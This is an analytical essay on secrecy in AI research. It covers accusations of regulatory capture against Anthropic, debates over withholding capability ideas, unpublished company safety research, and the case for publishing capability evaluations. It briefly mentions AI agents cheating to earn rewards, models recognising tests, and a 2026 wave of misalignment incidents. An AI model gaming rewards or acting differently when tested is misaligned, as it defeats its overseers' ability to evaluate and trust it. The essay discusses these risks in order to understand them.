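Taylor was worried about organisations that ask for trust, while people in industry mostly make an accusation about law. They call it regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. In their account, a leading AI company publicises the dangers of AI, and lawmakers respond by requiring licences, tests or reports that the leader can afford and its smaller competitors can't. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year, an invented figure. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn (2026) cites in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The cost would be about 0.015% of that, but it could be a start-up's whole budget. A law might also oblige developers of open-weight models to monitor users or cut them off,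 which nobody can do with a model that people have already downloaded.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research behind today's neural networks, has made this accusation for years. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that AI sceptics "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", Gizmodo reported. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* reports that he named Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and warned of a "catastrophe" in which a few companies control AI. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he also accused the leading companies of a "superiority complex" for thinking only they can be trusted to develop AI safely.

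A superiority complex is a more plausible motive than pure greed. Someone can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that he is the right person to control it, and therefore support exactly the rules that someone motivated only by greed would support.

LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic described a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun answered that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models.

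A month earlier David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, after he had left the government. He added that an agency for AI would work like America's motor vehicle offices (the "DMV"), with long queues of models waiting for approval while China went ahead.

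Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content. According to Kahn, he said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading AI companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer to the concern about start-ups, since an exempt company has no compliance costs. It is a weaker answer for a large developer of open models, such as Meta, which would be over the threshold.

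Kahn sides mostly with Amodei. San Francisco regulates sandwich shops, and large restaurant chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because opening a restaurant does not take billions of dollars' worth of computers. Amodei himself says that the cost of computing power tends to concentrate the AI industry, so even modest rules would apply to a market with few competitors to lose.

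In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict these models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) adds that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

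Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei answered on Anthropic's website that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, he wrote, but would do nothing about terrorists or hostile governments. He asked for three other things:

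- no sales of advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China
- action against large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's
- compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed

A critic can fairly say that the first two would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The third could block the release of a powerful open model, since nobody can recall weights after publication and the weights of a model that failed a test would have to stay private. That would not make open models illegal, but for the most capable ones the result might be similar.

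However, self-interest does not explain well why Anthropic alone did not sign the letter. Google and OpenAI also depend on selling access to closed models, so a ban on open ones should have suited them just as well, yet both signed. Perhaps they expected no ban and saw an easy way to look generous. Anthropic could have done the same and had more to gain from it, because people were already accusing it of wanting a monopoly.

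### The money behind the warnings

Sacks also says that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" has used donors' money to turn the American public against AI, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Many of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. Some of its members concluded that preventing future catastrophes, including those from AI, should come first.

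He relies on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI regulation or a halt to advanced systems. She traces much of their money to a small circle: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted over the collapse of his exchange FTX. By her count, they have spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy gave by far the most. She concludes that the movement is "top down", with no real grassroots.

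Open Philanthropy did not dispute the funding in its reply to Roytburg. It said that AI could speed up science and economic growth but "poses some unprecedented risks", that leaders across the political spectrum agree, and that it supports nonpartisan work on managing them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, argued more pointedly that a shared vocabulary does not mean anyone coordinates the groups on the map. He said that most people worry about AI because of cheating, bias and jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about, and that the fact that some rich people believe in a risk is no argument against it.

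Adelstein's second point damages Sacks's argument. Sacks's evidence that the money had an effect was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their media, politics, recent economic growth and much else. If the donors' campaign had caused the gap, one would at least expect Americans to worry mainly about what the campaign warns of.

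Weiss-Blatt's funding map is stronger evidence that a few people's opinions carry unusual weight than that donors pay for secrecy. When most of the money in a field comes from donors who think alike, a researcher who disagrees with them may find it harder to get a job. This can happen without instructions, because donors choose people who already agree with them and applicants learn what to write. But such money mostly pays for reports, campaigns and articles, which spread claims about AI. A funding map can't show that the donors also pay people to keep technical findings quiet.

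The network also has financial ties to the AI industry. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun pointed out a family connection: Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is Dario's sister and is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. The philosopher Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, predicted that Anthropic's share offering would bring effective altruism billions of dollars. If so, some of the people who fund warnings about AI will be richer when Anthropic does well, a conflict of interest that is the accusation's best evidence of a profit motive.

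However, people with a stake in Anthropic have a reason to want its rivals to know less, but no financial reason to want language models to stop improving, so secrecy that serves them would be a strange way to obstruct AI. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Torres and Williams may both be right about the ties.

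By September 2026, senior figures in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration's critics responded by calling the attacks a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI.

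### The charge of blocking knowledge

Regulatory capture differs from hiding technical knowledge. Someone who wants to frighten lawmakers has to publicise the danger, and Anthropic's critics in November 2025 were complaining about something it had published. A company could combine the two by announcing an alarming conclusion and withholding the evidence, which would be Taylor's pattern with a law as the result. An accuser would have to show both the regulatory capture and the concealment.

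Few people make the narrower charge that AI safety advocates deliberately slow the spread of knowledge about language models. LeCun comes closest. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he compared limiting access to AI to limiting use of the printing press in the 15th century, and called such limits "medieval obscurantism". He argues that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and that if a handful of American and Chinese companies own them, those companies' biases will reach everyone and harm democracy and smaller languages and cultures. He thinks people have greatly overstated the danger of AI helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

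At a Paris trade fair that year, LeCun said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. TechCentral.ie also quotes him as saying there, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He was talking about the American government, which had just restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, although his words almost exactly match the accusation discussed here.

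In November 2026, LeCun attacked Amodei personally. He wrote that Amodei's "spiel since GPT-2" was about "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and Amodei would stay in control. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him calling effective altruism a "messianic cult" that "basically owns Anthropic", and claiming that Amodei left OpenAI because he would not control it.

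LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei testifying to the US Senate in July 2023. In it, Amodei says that a company running its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do, and that it loses these abilities once it releases the weights. The clip is good evidence that he wanted developers to keep some control over powerful models, but it is poor evidence of a hidden motive, because he said so publicly and gave his reason.

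Amodei was a senior research executive at OpenAI when it held back the full GPT-2 model in February 2019. *New Scientist* called the fears about the model exaggerated the next day, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. Researchers at Cornell later rated the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale, giving 6.72 to the version OpenAI released in August and 6.91 to the full one. So by August, holding back the full model was preventing very little. This supports the view that OpenAI overestimated the danger, which is different from inventing it. OpenAI also published the full model that November, which someone planning to outlaw open models would have had little reason to do.

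LeCun does not seem to have settled on one account of Amodei. In October 2026 he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", and called AI leaders' talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings. The superiority complex could explain why he would also want control, but his fear would still be real and the accusation of malice would fail. At the United Nations, LeCun said he disagreed with some of his friends about these dangers, so he evidently does not think everyone who takes them seriously is a fraud.

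Sankar (2026), the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, makes a broader accusation in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*. He writes that effective altruists want to "restrict your access to the most important technology of the 21st century", and compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. As evidence, he cites the movement's philosophy and its overlapping institutions and fortunes. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has described something closer to suppressed science, but he was accusing the government. According to him, officials said that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

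"Knowledge" has two meanings in these complaints. LeCun and Sankar mostly mean what people can learn or do by using a model. Conjecture and MIRI were withholding knowledge of how to make models, or of ideas that might help someone make them. A company could sell its chatbot to everyone without revealing how it trained it. Publishing weights would give people some of both kinds of knowledge, which may be why the two get confused, but an argument for open weights does not show that anyone is hiding a discovery.

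The accusers have interests too. Meta was building its AI strategy on open models when LeCun made his 2023 charge. He now chairs AMI Labs, a company founded on the expectation that a new kind of AI will overtake language models, and helps run a project to train a shared open model. Sacks has a venture capital firm, and investors in start-ups tend to prefer light regulation. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more people can run their own models. None of this makes their arguments wrong, and LeCun kept defending open models after he left Meta. It would be odd to treat incentives as proof against Anthropic but not against its critics.

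### Documents, testimony and incentives

The documents are the firmest evidence, and they show people withholding information on purpose. MIRI and Conjecture wrote down their rules for doing so. Anthropic told METR that it had removed details that could help other developers, and Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation are meant to slow the spread of AI capabilities to China. But the organisations stated publicly what they were doing and why. The documents therefore confirm conduct and aims that nobody denied, and don't show whether there was also a concealed motive.

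There is less testimony about motives, and it conflicts. On the podcast where Sacks repeated his charge, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard from "multiple people I trust" that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker's account is weak evidence because he did not name the people or say that he had heard the remark himself. If Amodei did say it, that would show enormous ambition but would not be evidence of hidden research.

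There is better testimony that employees, at least, sincerely fear AI. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in a widely read post that people there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Forlini also cites a *Financial Times* report that staff at the leading companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun attributes this to paranoia. That staff sought counselling suggests they did not invent the danger to sell a product, although a chief executive could still exploit their fear.

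Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports Joe Lonsdale's warning that the safety rules favoured by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly. His opinion deserves some weight because he has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit if regulation protected it. But Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, has other technology investments that might suffer under such rules, so his interests are mixed. His warning is also about the rules' effects, which people can judge without knowing why anyone proposed them.

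The rest of the accusation is inferred from incentives: the cost of compliance, the donors' ties, and the usefulness of an alarm to the people who raise it. Such inferences can help an investigator decide where to look, but they don't prove the accusation, because a company that warned of a real danger and proposed a sensible rule would often benefit in the same way.

We learn more about a company's motives when it acts against its incentives. The *Financial Times* found that about 5 in every 1,000 words Anthropic and Amodei wrote in 2026 were about risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports these figures and critics' suggestion that such talk helped bring about the American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. If the critics are right, Anthropic lost customers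 because of its warnings. It may not have foreseen this, or it may have accepted a short-term loss for a long-term advantage, but the loss is still some evidence that the warnings were more than a sales technique.

None of these accusers has produced proof of coordinated concealment, such as a message in which several organisations agree to hide technical findings for their own benefit, a grant that pays for silence, or testimony from an insider who took part. Conjecture did invite other organisations to adopt its secrecy rules, but it did so in public, and none publicly accepted.

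## The view that secrecy is sincere but harms safety research

Beren Millidge entered AI safety believing that researchers should keep potentially dangerous ideas secret. He largely changed his mind after seeing how this worked in practice, and in a 2023 essay he argued that secrecy was justified only in exceptional cases. He still thought that someone who discovered a completely new way to train models 100 times faster should generally keep it private, but he objected to secrecy about the many lesser ideas that people treat as information hazards. He mostly assumed good faith and blamed ordinary social pressures. He relied on his own observations, so outsiders can't check much of his evidence.

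### Ideas that nobody tests

If a researcher keeps an idea secret, critics can't tell her that someone has already tried it, or that it is obviously wrong. In machine learning, even a good critic often can't judge an idea from a description, because many clever ideas fail in practice and some that sounded stupid have worked very well. Somebody has to test the idea, which is fiddly and slow. Millidge found that alignment researchers often lacked the desire or ability to run such experiments, and that people around them often looked down on the experiments as capabilities work.

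People who kept their ideas secret also rarely searched the literature properly. A search is tedious, and someone who thinks an idea is too dangerous to pursue has little reason to find out whether it is new. Millidge says that people often told him they had ideas that might substantially advance capabilities. When they later told him what the ideas were, he recognised ones that had been published years earlier, with such mixed results that few people used them. Even an idea that is missing from the literature may not be new, because academics seldom publish failures. Several doctoral students may have tried the obvious idea, found that it didn't work and moved on.

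Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has 20 ideas that would be dangerous if they worked, and one of them does. If she tests them all, she learns that her alarming ideas are usually wrong. If she keeps them all secret and tests none, she may go on believing that all 20 are dangerous, which will make her more nervous about the next one. In the earlier example of a safety group with a new finding, the decision depended on whether developers had a 20% or a 40% chance of being able to use it. If Millidge is right, people who keep a lot of secrets will tend to overestimate that chance.

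### Many contributors, or a few

Millidge thinks strict secrecy relies on a false picture of science, in which one genius solves alignment and everyone else hardly matters. He accepts that a few people contribute far more than the rest. But he expects alignment to require a deep understanding of how networks learn, a lot of software for monitoring and testing, and international regulation, all of which is more than any one person could do. If knowledge of new advances had stayed with the people who were already machine learning experts in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, he argues, almost everyone who has contributed since would have had no way into the field.

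He therefore doubts that a small circle of trusted researchers, which Soares and Conjecture favoured, can make up for the loss of open discussion. Its members would be swamped with requests to judge other people's secrets, and there is no reason to think that the people who were prominent early on will have most of the good ideas. Capabilities research already has more people and quicker feedback, so alignment researchers will fall further behind if they share less than their competitors.

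MIRI thought secrecy would do less harm, since few outsiders seemed to be getting much from its papers. Both views may be right about different kinds of work. A few people can develop an abstract theory on their own, but research on trained models advances through many small experiments that others repeat and extend, so secrecy probably does more damage there.

Secrecy also makes work harder inside an organisation. An employee who may not discuss her project with the person at the next desk can't ask for help or find her own mistake by explaining the problem aloud. Unpublished results gradually lose relevance. According to Millidge, people sometimes hesitated to share even papers that were already public, which left alignment researchers less informed about current AI. He adds that withholding an idea from a fellow alignment researcher implies that she might misuse it, and that people who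 don't trust each other will struggle to solve alignment together. Conjecture's calculation about leaks partly answers the point about distrust, because a secret can get out even if everyone who knows it is very reliable.

### Status and power

Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea appears both clever and responsible. Nobody can check the claim, so exaggerating it doesn't risk embarrassment. Millidge compares this to a market in which traders can't bet against an overpriced share. Taylor had made a similar point about organisations that say they have secret reasons for alarm. Millidge applies it to individuals, and he doesn't assume they are dishonest, since people who are admired and never corrected will sincerely overrate their ideas.

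Access to secrets then becomes a mark of rank. Senior people see more secrets and usually decide what counts as one. It is also very hard to argue with a leader who cites secret reasons for a decision. Millidge warns that a cynical leader could exploit this to stop employees from discussing the leader's behaviour with each other, demand obedience for secret reasons, or threaten to fire whistleblowers for leaking.

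This is the closest Millidge comes to alleging malice, but he describes what secrecy makes possible and gives no example of a leader doing it. Conjecture's rules gave Leahy much of the power that worries Millidge, though they also prohibited using secrecy to benefit the company's reputation.

### When to keep quiet

Millidge would let people call something an information hazard only if they had strong experimental evidence and it met four conditions:

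1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the typical paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.
2. It works on real systems at scale.
3. The field doesn't already know about it.
4. It is purely about capabilities and has no implications for safety.

The safety group in the earlier example has found a new way to read a model's internal states and suspects that developers could turn it into a better training method. The group has no experiment showing faster training, so it fails the first two conditions. It may meet the third if it has searched the literature. It fails the fourth because the finding is useful for safety. Under Millidge's rule, the group should therefore publish, whereas under the earlier calculation it should not if the chance of helping developers was 40%. The results differ because the calculation weights a suspected harm by its probability,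 while Millidge ignores suspicions because he thinks they are usually wrong.

The fourth condition is the hardest to defend because, read literally, it would forbid withholding even a finding that helped safety slightly and capabilities enormously.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher with an interest in neuroscience, replied that the four conditions might have been an improvement where Millidge worked but made a poor general rule. He objected to the second in particular. Byrnes expects that AI powerful enough to transform the world will need a new approach. He compares today's systems to aeroplanes and future ones to rockets, and points out that inventing rocket fuel would be important progress even though it wouldn't make an aeroplane fly better. He thinks the most hazardous AI research may be obscure theoretical neuroscience, whose models do nothing impressive yet, because a full understanding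 of the brain would show people how to build such an AI.

If Byrnes is right about this, Millidge's test would miss the most dangerous ideas. But theorists who can't test an idea they think is dangerous also can't find out that it doesn't work, which leaves them open to the kind of self-deception that Millidge wanted to prevent.

Byrnes also asked who would be saying what to whom. Somebody has probably already proposed the next big breakthrough and been ignored. A stranger who repeats the proposal does no harm, even if it is correct, because people make such claims all the time. A famous researcher giving a conference keynote, or someone publishing ready-to-run code, might do a lot of harm. This is a good argument against Leake's near-total silence, since most people who write about AI are much more like the stranger.

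For an idea that does seem risky, Byrnes would ask whether capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish it anyway before transformative AI arrives. If so, it may make sense to work on something else and return to the idea once it is public. Waiting usually does little harm as long as there is other important work to do, and it avoids wasted time if the idea turns out to be wrong. But the delay has limited benefit, because others would soon rediscover the idea.

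Byrnes said his own experience was very different from Millidge's. Millidge worked closer to mainstream capabilities research and had been at Conjecture, which, as Byrnes understood it, wanted to lead the world in some AI capabilities. Staff at a company like that would have more to hide than a theorist working alone, so Millidge's stories may not be typical of the field.

### What a community cannot discuss

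Secrecy can also affect people who have no secrets. *Self-censorship is probably bad for epistemology* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) describes how members of LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI alignment, avoid saying anything that might advance capabilities. They don't mention a published paper that they consider a big advance, or say what they think is still missing for AGI, because they don't want to draw attention to it. Others then have to reason without that information, and the resulting mistakes spread to topics that seem unrelated, because people whose conversation approaches a forbidden idea have to avoid it or stop talking.

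Secrecy clearly hinders forecasting. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive usually disagree about what is missing, and they can't settle this if neither side will say what it thinks is missing.

DaemonicSigil would not publish a design for AGI either, and proposed ways to talk more freely without telling everyone:

- running experiments privately and telling only a few trusted friends
- forming confidential groups, for example for people who forecast AI progress
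- giving outsiders an address to which they can send ideas, with a working demonstration required to discourage cranks
- letting forum members hide a post from anyone who isn't logged in or lacks a good reputation on the site

The demonstrations and private experiments would address Millidge's complaint that nobody tests secret ideas, but they would do less about his doubts that a small circle can replace a whole field. DaemonicSigil gives no example of a wrong conclusion that the forum reached because members held back, so the size of the problem is unknown.

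### Researchers outside the companies

Independent alignment researchers also worry about what the AI companies hide from them. For years, technology companies attracted academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, the top AI firms began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. An outsider may then spend a year studying a model built with methods the companies have already abandoned, or solving a problem that one of them solved long ago.

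The gap could widen if companies stop releasing their best models. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected a public release. Participants also saw pressures to release such models, including the money from selling them and a culture of boasting about them. Twenty predictions are weak evidence, though they come from people who work in the field.

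Open weights have eased the problem, since outsiders can download and study models as strong as Kimi K3. They still can't see how the leading American companies train their models.

One proposed remedy is a private research network. Independent researchers would agree not to leak, compete or publish without permission, and in return companies or safety groups would share unpublished work with them. Academics and doctoral students would mostly stay away because they need publications, and every new member would increase the risk of a leak. Somebody who had earlier suggested a similar scheme contacted several researchers and found that it didn't seem to solve a problem any of them had. This is slight evidence against the view that secrecy harms safety research, although people who stayed independent may have chosen topics that didn't require the companies' secrets.

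### Safety findings that companies keep

The case for keeping capabilities research secret does not obviously extend to safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, examines why companies leave some of their safety research unpublished. Much of the explanation is probably mundane. Writing a good paper takes time, teams are busy with the next release, and a string of small engineering improvements doesn't feel like a discovery. For other findings, companies have both respectable and selfish reasons to keep quiet, which the table lists.

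| Finding | A respectable reason to withhold it | A selfish reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| A method that makes models more reliable | It might also speed up capabilities research | Competitors would get a better product free |
| A way round the safeguards of a released model | Misusers would copy it | It would embarrass the company |
| An early sign of a serious problem | It may be a false alarm | Bad publicity, especially without a solution |
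| A safety technique that is expensive to run | Staff may lack the time to write it up | Critics would ask why the company doesn't use it |

The essay gives another reason for silence, which is that future models will learn from text on the internet. If that text is full of research about AI systems deceiving people, the models may learn to predict that they will do the same. Alex Turner, who named this "self-fulfilling misalignment", does not think pessimists should stop sharing their opinions, partly because the text they withheld would be a tiny part of the training data.

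A company might also hold back a safety method so that it is ready for strict new laws before its rivals, or so that it can sell itself as the only safe choice. However, a reader pointed out that customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, while a slightly lower risk of human extinction benefits everyone, customers or not. Companies therefore have the strongest commercial reason to hide methods that also make a product work better. Another reader said this category includes much of the companies' work on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly.

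People who have worked at OpenAI give mixed accounts of how much safety research it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work "isn't published" and that the company should release more. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI did publish most of its research relevant to human extinction. Both may be correct, because French-Owen said most of the safety effort went into practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Gao also warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to extinction risks.

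The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that new rules at Google DeepMind delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. *On closed-door AI safety research* also draws on statements by two Anthropic researchers. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that staff were largely free to publish, but teams often weighed how useful the research would be against the effort of publishing it.

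These accounts show that all three companies leave some safety research unpublished. They come from a handful of people, some of them anonymous, and can't show how much research is unpublished or how useful outsiders would find it. The clearest evidence that companies hoard safety knowledge for commercial reasons comes from the self-driving car industry. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who work in it and found that they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, which made their companies reluctant to share crash data.

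### Counting what is missing

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to estimate from titles which of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in DeepMind's index were about safety. The estimated safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. But the count left out a separate Anthropic site for alignment research, and it gave a short post the same weight as a major paper.

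A reader raised the more basic objection that companies publish so little of their work on frontier language models that no one can tell from public data what fraction of it concerns safety. The safety share of publications can rise because a company does more safety research or because it stops publishing everything else.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) has the same limitation on a larger scale. It identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 generative AI papers from five big companies and six American universities. It also says that companies increasingly keep findings internal, but a collection of published papers can't show how many go unpublished.

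Open safety research has grown quickly despite the companies' secrecy, though it might have grown faster or been better without it. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of the total, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Most of these papers had no identified link to a safety organisation or funder. Some topics are still almost absent. Only five papers were about "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. Companies may be hiding their work on this topic, few people may be doing any, or researchers may be publishing it on blogs, which the count left out.

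Researchers also check the public record for safety information that should be there. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 13 highly autonomous AI agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that when companies call a model low-risk, they often describe their methods vaguely and rely on internal testers. Readers of either source cannot tell whether a company hid a test or never ran it. Asking the companies doesn't always help. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer a safety survey from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

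A better count would need someone with access to the companies' internal research. Outside evaluators have come closest, and their work gives some support to Millidge's argument about feedback. METR's evaluators saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and much other internal data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also separately assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret it. More critics would be especially useful for evidence this ambiguous.

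In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that companies and evaluators were still arguing over what the evaluators could publish, partly because information about a model's risks can overlap with trade secrets. METR's job is to judge a model's risks, so even this access won't necessarily produce a list of the safety findings that other researchers could have used.

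## The case for publishing what models can do

Some people who fear powerful AI want the public to know much more about what it can do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who headed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argued for this in 2023. ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things. The team had to decide how much to publish. Christiano wrote at its request but spoke only for himself, and he expected many effective altruists to disagree.

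### What Christiano wanted to share

Christiano was mainly concerned with language model agents. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take many steps towards a goal, for example by searching the web or running code. He wanted researchers to publish:

- the tasks and methods they use to test agents
- the results for particular agents
- descriptions of what agents do well and badly
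- small improvements in how to build an agent, where these are hard to separate from the test results

The list doesn't include methods for training stronger models. Its last item is the most controversial because it would help anyone trying to build a better agent.

Christiano thought most of the danger over the next few years came from the possibility of AI taking people by surprise. A company that underestimates its model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. It may also assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust the results of a test that the model recognised. Governments need the information too. Christiano expected evidence of dangerous abilities to be one of the main things that moved them to act, unless there was a disaster as obvious as an AI taking over a data centre. He believed a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by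 "tens of percent".

Publication can do harm, since impressive results may attract investment and developers can use a list of weaknesses to decide what to fix. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what they can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. The people most eager to build AI quickly were already running short of chips and trained researchers, so a little more enthusiasm would not speed them up much.

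He also doubted that progress depended on any one person's idea. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3.

These reasons suggest the harm is modest, but they don't support a figure as specific as 5 or 10. Investors are outsiders too, so published results may inform them as much as they inform governments. Christiano accepted that some would invest sooner, but he thought this would leave less room for rapid growth later.

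### Speeding up agents

Christiano also suggested, more tentatively, that faster progress on agents might be harmless or even good. One reason was that if an agent splits a large task into small steps and writes each one down, a person can check them. Another was that developers could reach a given level of ability with a smaller model, which he thought was less likely to deceive them.

His other reason was what he called an "overhang". Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, many cheap improvements would be left for somebody to make all at once. By his estimate, work on agents that brought AI forward by one day now would delay it by half a day later, because those improvements would already have been made. He also thought an extra day at that later stage was worth about two days now, since researchers would have more dangerous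 systems to study and governments would be paying more attention.

The net effect of losing a day now, measured in present days, is rv − 1, where r is the number of days regained later and v is the value of a later day relative to a present one. Christiano guessed that r is 0.5 and v is 2, which gives 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the gain and the loss cancel out. But he thought r could reasonably be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, which puts the net effect anywhere from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. The earlier model of when to publish treated every month as equally valuable, so it would have counted only the loss. Christiano did not recommend speeding up agents on purpose, and he strongly discouraged doing so in the name of safety.

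Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall but rejected the claim that better agents would be safer. He pointed out that Auto-GPT, a well-known agent that split tasks into subtasks, did not work. He expected developers to train agents "end to end" instead, rewarding them for completing long, complicated tasks and letting them find their own methods. Such agents would be hard to check, and Habryka considered this one of the worst directions AI could take. Christiano replied that written reasoning already improved models' performance, and he offered to bet that its advantage over immediate answers would grow.

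Later events support Habryka's worry. Cotra describes a wave of misalignment incidents in 2026, after which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. This is the kind of training Habryka had in mind. Christiano had thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious tendency to earn rewards by cheating.

Christiano's main argument does not depend on his claim that faster agents are harmless. Another commenter was much less sure of that claim than he was, but accepted his reasons for wanting people to understand capabilities. The commenter thought these reasons were enough to justify publishing a good deal about test results, while taking great care over anything that might reveal how to build stronger models. Christiano agreed that these reasons were probably the more important part of his case.

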